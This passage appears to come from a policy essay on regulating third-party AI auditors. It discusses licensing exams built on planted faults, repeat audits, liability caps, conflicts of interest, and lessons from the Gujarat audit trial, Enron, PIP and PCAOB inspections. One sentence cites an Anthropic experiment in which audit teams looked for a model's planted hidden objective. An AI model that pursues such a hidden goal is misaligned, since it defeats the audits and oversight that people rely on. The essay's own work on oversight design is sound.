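Suppose the body plants five faults in a hiring tool and passes anyone who finds at least four. If an auditor finds each fault with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of passing is 5*p*^4(1 − *p*) + *p*^5. A good auditor, who finds each fault with probability 0.95, passes about 98% of the time. A mediocre one, with a probability of 0.7, still passes about 53% of the time, but would miss almost a third of the faults in real work.

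Retakes make the exam even easier to pass by luck. With three attempts, the mediocre auditor has an 89% chance of passing at least once. Requiring candidates to find all five faults would keep out most mediocre auditors, but it would also fail almost a quarter of the good ones, a serious loss in a field so short of experts. Making the exam longer works much better than raising the pass mark.

| Exam | Mediocre auditor passes (*p* = 0.7) | Good auditor passes (*p* = 0.95) |
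|---|---|---|
| Find at least 4 of 5 faults | 53% | 98% |
| Find all 5 faults | 17% | 77% |
| Find at least 17 of 20 faults | 11% | 98% |

If half the applicants were good and half mediocre, about 35% of those who passed the first exam would be mediocre. With 20 faults and a pass mark of 17, the figure would be about 10%.

Twenty serious faults would take a long time to find. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted objective, teams had three days to find one hidden problem. A licensing body could spread the exam over four years, setting five new faults a year and adding up the results. In the meantime, auditors would hold a provisional licence and work under someone with a full one. The first few full licence holders would have to qualify another way, perhaps through a longer exam or a close review of their past audits.

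The calculation also assumes that an auditor is equally likely to find every fault, but real auditors have blind spots. One who knows nothing about security could miss all three security faults in the long exam, find the other 17 and pass. The exam therefore needs a separate pass mark for each specialism, with enough faults in each to make the result meaningful. This is a good argument for the endorsements that Brundage and colleagues propose. Auditors who will work as a team should take the exam as a team, and their licence for a specialism should lapse when the people who passed that part leave.

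An auditor could also find every planted fault by reporting 200 suspicions and letting the examiner pick out the right ones. The exam should include harmless features that look suspicious, and deduct marks for false alarms, which in a real audit could delay a safe product or ruin a company's reputation. The body would need new faults each time, because auditors may tell others what was in the exam.

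### Checking finished audits

Auditors who do well in an exam, where they know they are being watched, may still be less careful on a dull audit for a friendly client. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor, with the same access, repeat some audits. Repeating an audit could cost nearly as much as the original, so an overseer might repeat only the most important parts, such as the tests behind the main conclusion.

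For ordinary products, the overseer would have to choose a sample of audits to repeat. If it repeats one in ten at random, an auditor who does two careless audits a year has a 19% chance of having at least one of them repeated that year, and a 65% chance over five years. That may be enough to deter carelessness if the penalty is losing the licence. The overseer could raise these chances by repeating more audits by firms that have attracted complaints or that never find anything wrong.

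So few companies need frontier audits that an overseer could examine every audit, and it should, because a single bad one could leave a dangerous model in use. The overseer would need the same access to confidential evidence as the original auditor, which California's laws do not provide. A statute that requires a developer to give its auditor access should therefore require it to give the overseer the same access.

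### Who pays for a bad audit?

Auditors face two kinds of lawsuit. A developer might sue over a critical report that drove away customers or lowered its share price, or the victims of an accident might sue because the auditor failed to spot the fault that caused it.

Brundage and colleagues fear that the threat of lawsuits will keep auditors away from the most dangerous systems, where they could do the most good. Most auditors have far less money than the developers they examine. An auditor that earned $500,000 from an audit could not pay for $1 billion of damage, and no sensible firm would take that risk for such a fee. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour", a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. It would also stop developers from suspending the accounts of researchers who test their models responsibly.

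The case for protecting auditors is much stronger against lawsuits from developers than against lawsuits from victims. If a developer can sue over an honest finding, auditors will soften their findings. Full protection from victims' lawsuits would remove one of the main reasons for auditors to be careful, and Brundage and colleagues warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable.

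A law could avoid that gap by leaving the developer fully liable and capping what the auditor owes for an honest mistake. With a cap of ten times the fee, the auditor in this example would owe at most $5 million, which it could insure against. The cap would not apply to an auditor that knowingly signed a false report or listed tests in the report that it had not done. It would cover only licensed auditors that kept records good enough for an inspector to repeat the work.

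## How can auditors stay independent when the audited company pays?

Exams, inspections and lawsuits can punish an auditor for bad work, but they don't remove the main temptation to be lenient. In most audit markets, the audited company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year, so auditors known for being strict lose clients to those known for being lenient.

Suppose a developer's contract is worth $10 million to an auditor over five years, and a critical report raises the chance of losing it from 10% to 50%. Publishing the critical report then costs the auditor $4 million on average. If a softened report has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty must be $80 million to cancel the gain from softening it. If the chance is 20%, $20 million is enough.

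Evaluators who charge nothing can face similar pressure. Brundage and colleagues point out that these evaluators need a developer's cooperation to see its next model, so they may avoid findings that could lead the developer to withdraw access. METR took no fee for its work at Anthropic but needed Anthropic's permission to do it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper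 measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial of a different arrangement, which they ran with the regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
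- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

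The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old rules, which the auditors did not expect. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 56% of readings actually met the standard, but the auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher.

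Under the new rules, that gap shrank to about 5 points, so false reports of compliance fell by roughly 80%. Better auditors do not explain the change, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied.

Plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

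The regulator's enforcement practice probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They could not separate the effects of its four parts, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. They also warn that the reform's effect might fade over time, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

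### How much of this applies to AI?

AI auditors have the same incentive to please the companies that pay them, and the usual safeguards are just as weak. Gujarat already had qualified, certified auditors and limited how long they could work for a client. California's new criteria for expertise may keep out incompetent auditors, but the Gujarat results suggest that competent ones will still slant their reports in the client's favor if their income depends on it.

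Random assignment is harder when there are few auditors to assign. Between 34 and 42 firms took part in each year of the Indian experiment, while only a handful of organisations could examine a frontier developer. A small market might have one advantage, since each firm's reputation is more valuable and more visible. But Duflo and colleagues note that American experience suggests even a very concentrated market needs oversight to keep reports reliable.

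Back-checks also require measurements that can be repeated. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later with the same instrument, but an AI developer may have changed its model by then. Some findings also depend on judgement, and two honest experts can disagree about whether a developer's safety team has enough authority. If the company keeps a copy of the version tested, a second auditor could still repeat much of the audit, for example by recalculating a hiring tool's impact ratios or rerunning a sample of attacks on a frontier model. An accuracy bonus would suit these parts of the work, but if it covered nothing else, auditors might neglect the questions that need judgement.

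Honest audit reports may also have less effect in AI than they did in Gujarat, where the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. In Illinois, an unfavorable audit will not block a model's release.

### Enron and PIP

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to expose. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen therefore stood to lose more than an audit fee if it offended Enron, though nobody can prove that this made it lenient. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bans auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

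The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined its business records or the implants.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left liability to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

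A certifier that competes on price has little reason to do more than the law requires, so the legal minimum has to be strict enough. EU rules now require certifiers to make surprise visits to medical device makers. An AI auditor could similarly test a product through an ordinary customer account, without telling the company when.

### What the PCAOB finds

American public companies choose and pay their own auditors, but the PCAOB oversees these firms and inspects their audits. Its inspectors look for audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The company's accounts may still be correct when an audit has this deficiency.

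*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with these deficiencies.

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better than these figures suggest. Even so, inspectors keep finding serious gaps, although financial auditing is an old profession with detailed standards and licensed staff. The results are worse still for brokerage firms, where inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

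The Big Four's sudden improvement may be partly real. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the fall in its own rate from 28% to 5%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) casts doubt on the improvement. Earlier trends pointed to a combined rate of 14% to 17%, and the article estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that a fall as large as the actual one would happen by chance. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a change in which audits the inspectors chose could still explain the fall. Abroad, by contrast, listed-company audits with at least one finding increased slightly in 2025, according to an international survey of audit regulators reported in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

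The article suggests that the board or its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. It describes this as speculation, because firms challenge draft findings in private.

The PCAOB's political position makes the suspicion harder to dismiss. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, though the Senate took that part out. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget and staff. Enforcement slowed after the PCAOB's chair left in July 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed actions over auditing that year before she left and five afterwards. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the board planned to close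 its Office of the Investor Advocate. It is not about to disappear, however. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that it has adopted plans up to 2030.

An overseer for AI auditors would be open to the same pressure, especially if a government wanted its leading AI companies to look safe. A law could make interference easier to see by requiring the overseer to publish any finding it drops after an auditor objects, along with its reason for dropping it.

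### Rules that leave the client in charge

The simplest remedy is to forbid particular conflicts of interest, as Illinois and California have both done. Both states ban fees that depend on the audit's result, and Illinois also bans financial interests between developer and auditor. California's AB 1405 bars registered auditors from any audit where a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

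These bans are useful, but an auditor with a fixed fee and no shares in the client still wants next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, and there may not be that many. It could meet the limit more easily if it also audited hiring tools or banks' AI systems.

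Share ownership is also a problem because many of the best-qualified people have worked for a frontier developer and hold shares they cannot sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose their shares.

A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between auditor and client. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 set it at 12 months in both directions. According to the official summary on CalMatters, the final law restricts such moves only during the audit itself. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the client days later. The longer wait would have made recruitment harder in a field already short of experts, since few people will become auditors if it closes off their next job. A compromise would be to keep the 12 months for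 lead auditors, who control the conclusions, and let recent employees of a developer do narrow technical tasks under supervision.

Limits on consulting address the problem Andersen had. Since neither state's rules mention consulting by name, an explicit ban would be clearer. It should also cover in-kind help beyond what the audit needs, such as large gifts of computing credits.

Mandatory rotation forces a company to change auditors after a fixed number of years. Three former heads of the SEC supported it after Enron, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A new auditor may notice problems the old one had learned to ignore, and an auditor who is leaving anyway has less to lose by being critical. But the company still chooses the replacement, and Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting. Frequent rotation would also waste the months an auditor spends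 learning how a frontier developer works. Neither state's new law appears to require rotation.

### Taking the choice away

Random assignment goes further because the company can no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. It could work even with few auditors. If four firms were qualified and one had a conflict of interest, a regulator could pick one of the other three at random. The company could object to an auditor because of a conflict of interest, but not because the auditor is known to be strict. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, so each assignment might last three years.

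When auditors are assigned to companies, their fee must be fixed, or the company can still bargain with the auditor it is given. The fee must also be high enough to cover the cost of the work, because underpaid auditors would skip measurements, as auditors in Gujarat used to do.

Pooled funding pays for audits from a common fund. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources, including insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. They do not recommend one yet because there is so little evidence on how well each works. In both Illinois and California, the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor.

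Illinois could change who pays auditors without creating a new kind of charge. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the state will bill large frontier developers for a share of the cost of running its law. If five developers each needed a $3 million audit every year, the state could collect $15 million a year from them, choose the auditors and pay them itself. The auditors would depend on the state, which might underpay them or prefer firms that wouldn't embarrass it. Setting the levy by statute and assigning auditors at random would limit these risks.

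If legislators won't go that far, they could let each developer choose from a list of qualified auditors but require a three-year appointment and allow dismissal only if the regulator agrees. The developer could still pick the firm it expected to be most lenient, but it could not punish that firm for an unwelcome finding in the first year.

For frontier developers, random assignment with pooled funding seems the best option, since there are few enough for a regulator to manage. It also has the best evidence, though that evidence comes from factories. For the many small makers of hiring and credit tools, assigning every auditor might be too cumbersome, and random back-checks would probably bring much of the benefit at a lower cost.

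### Auditors who work inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. According to Krywko, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators' access would be comparable to that of the company's own risk teams.

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician and AI auditor, objects that auditors given a badge and a desk at the company will join the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Pooled funding would not prevent this, because the capture comes from friendship and shared assumptions rather than money.

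Keeping auditors out of the building also limits their contact with staff. Chiodo himself argues that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. An engineer is more likely to mention a skipped safety check to an auditor she sees every day than to a stranger with a questionnaire.

Anthropic compares the METR staff it has let in to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks, but the comparison is only partly reassuring. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff were too deferential to the banks, and some of those he interviewed spoke of regulatory capture. METR's staff have less protection than those examiners if the relationship deteriorates, because they are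 at Anthropic by agreement, while the examiners worked for a public authority, had legal powers and could not be sent away by a bank.

Auditors who work inside a company grow loyal to it gradually, so a short posting should carry less risk of capture than one lasting several years. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, for example, took eleven weeks. For longer assignments, an audit firm could move its people to another client every year or so and keep part of the team in its own offices to review their evidence. Auditors inside the company who wanted to soften a finding would then have to persuade colleagues who had never met the staff it concerned.
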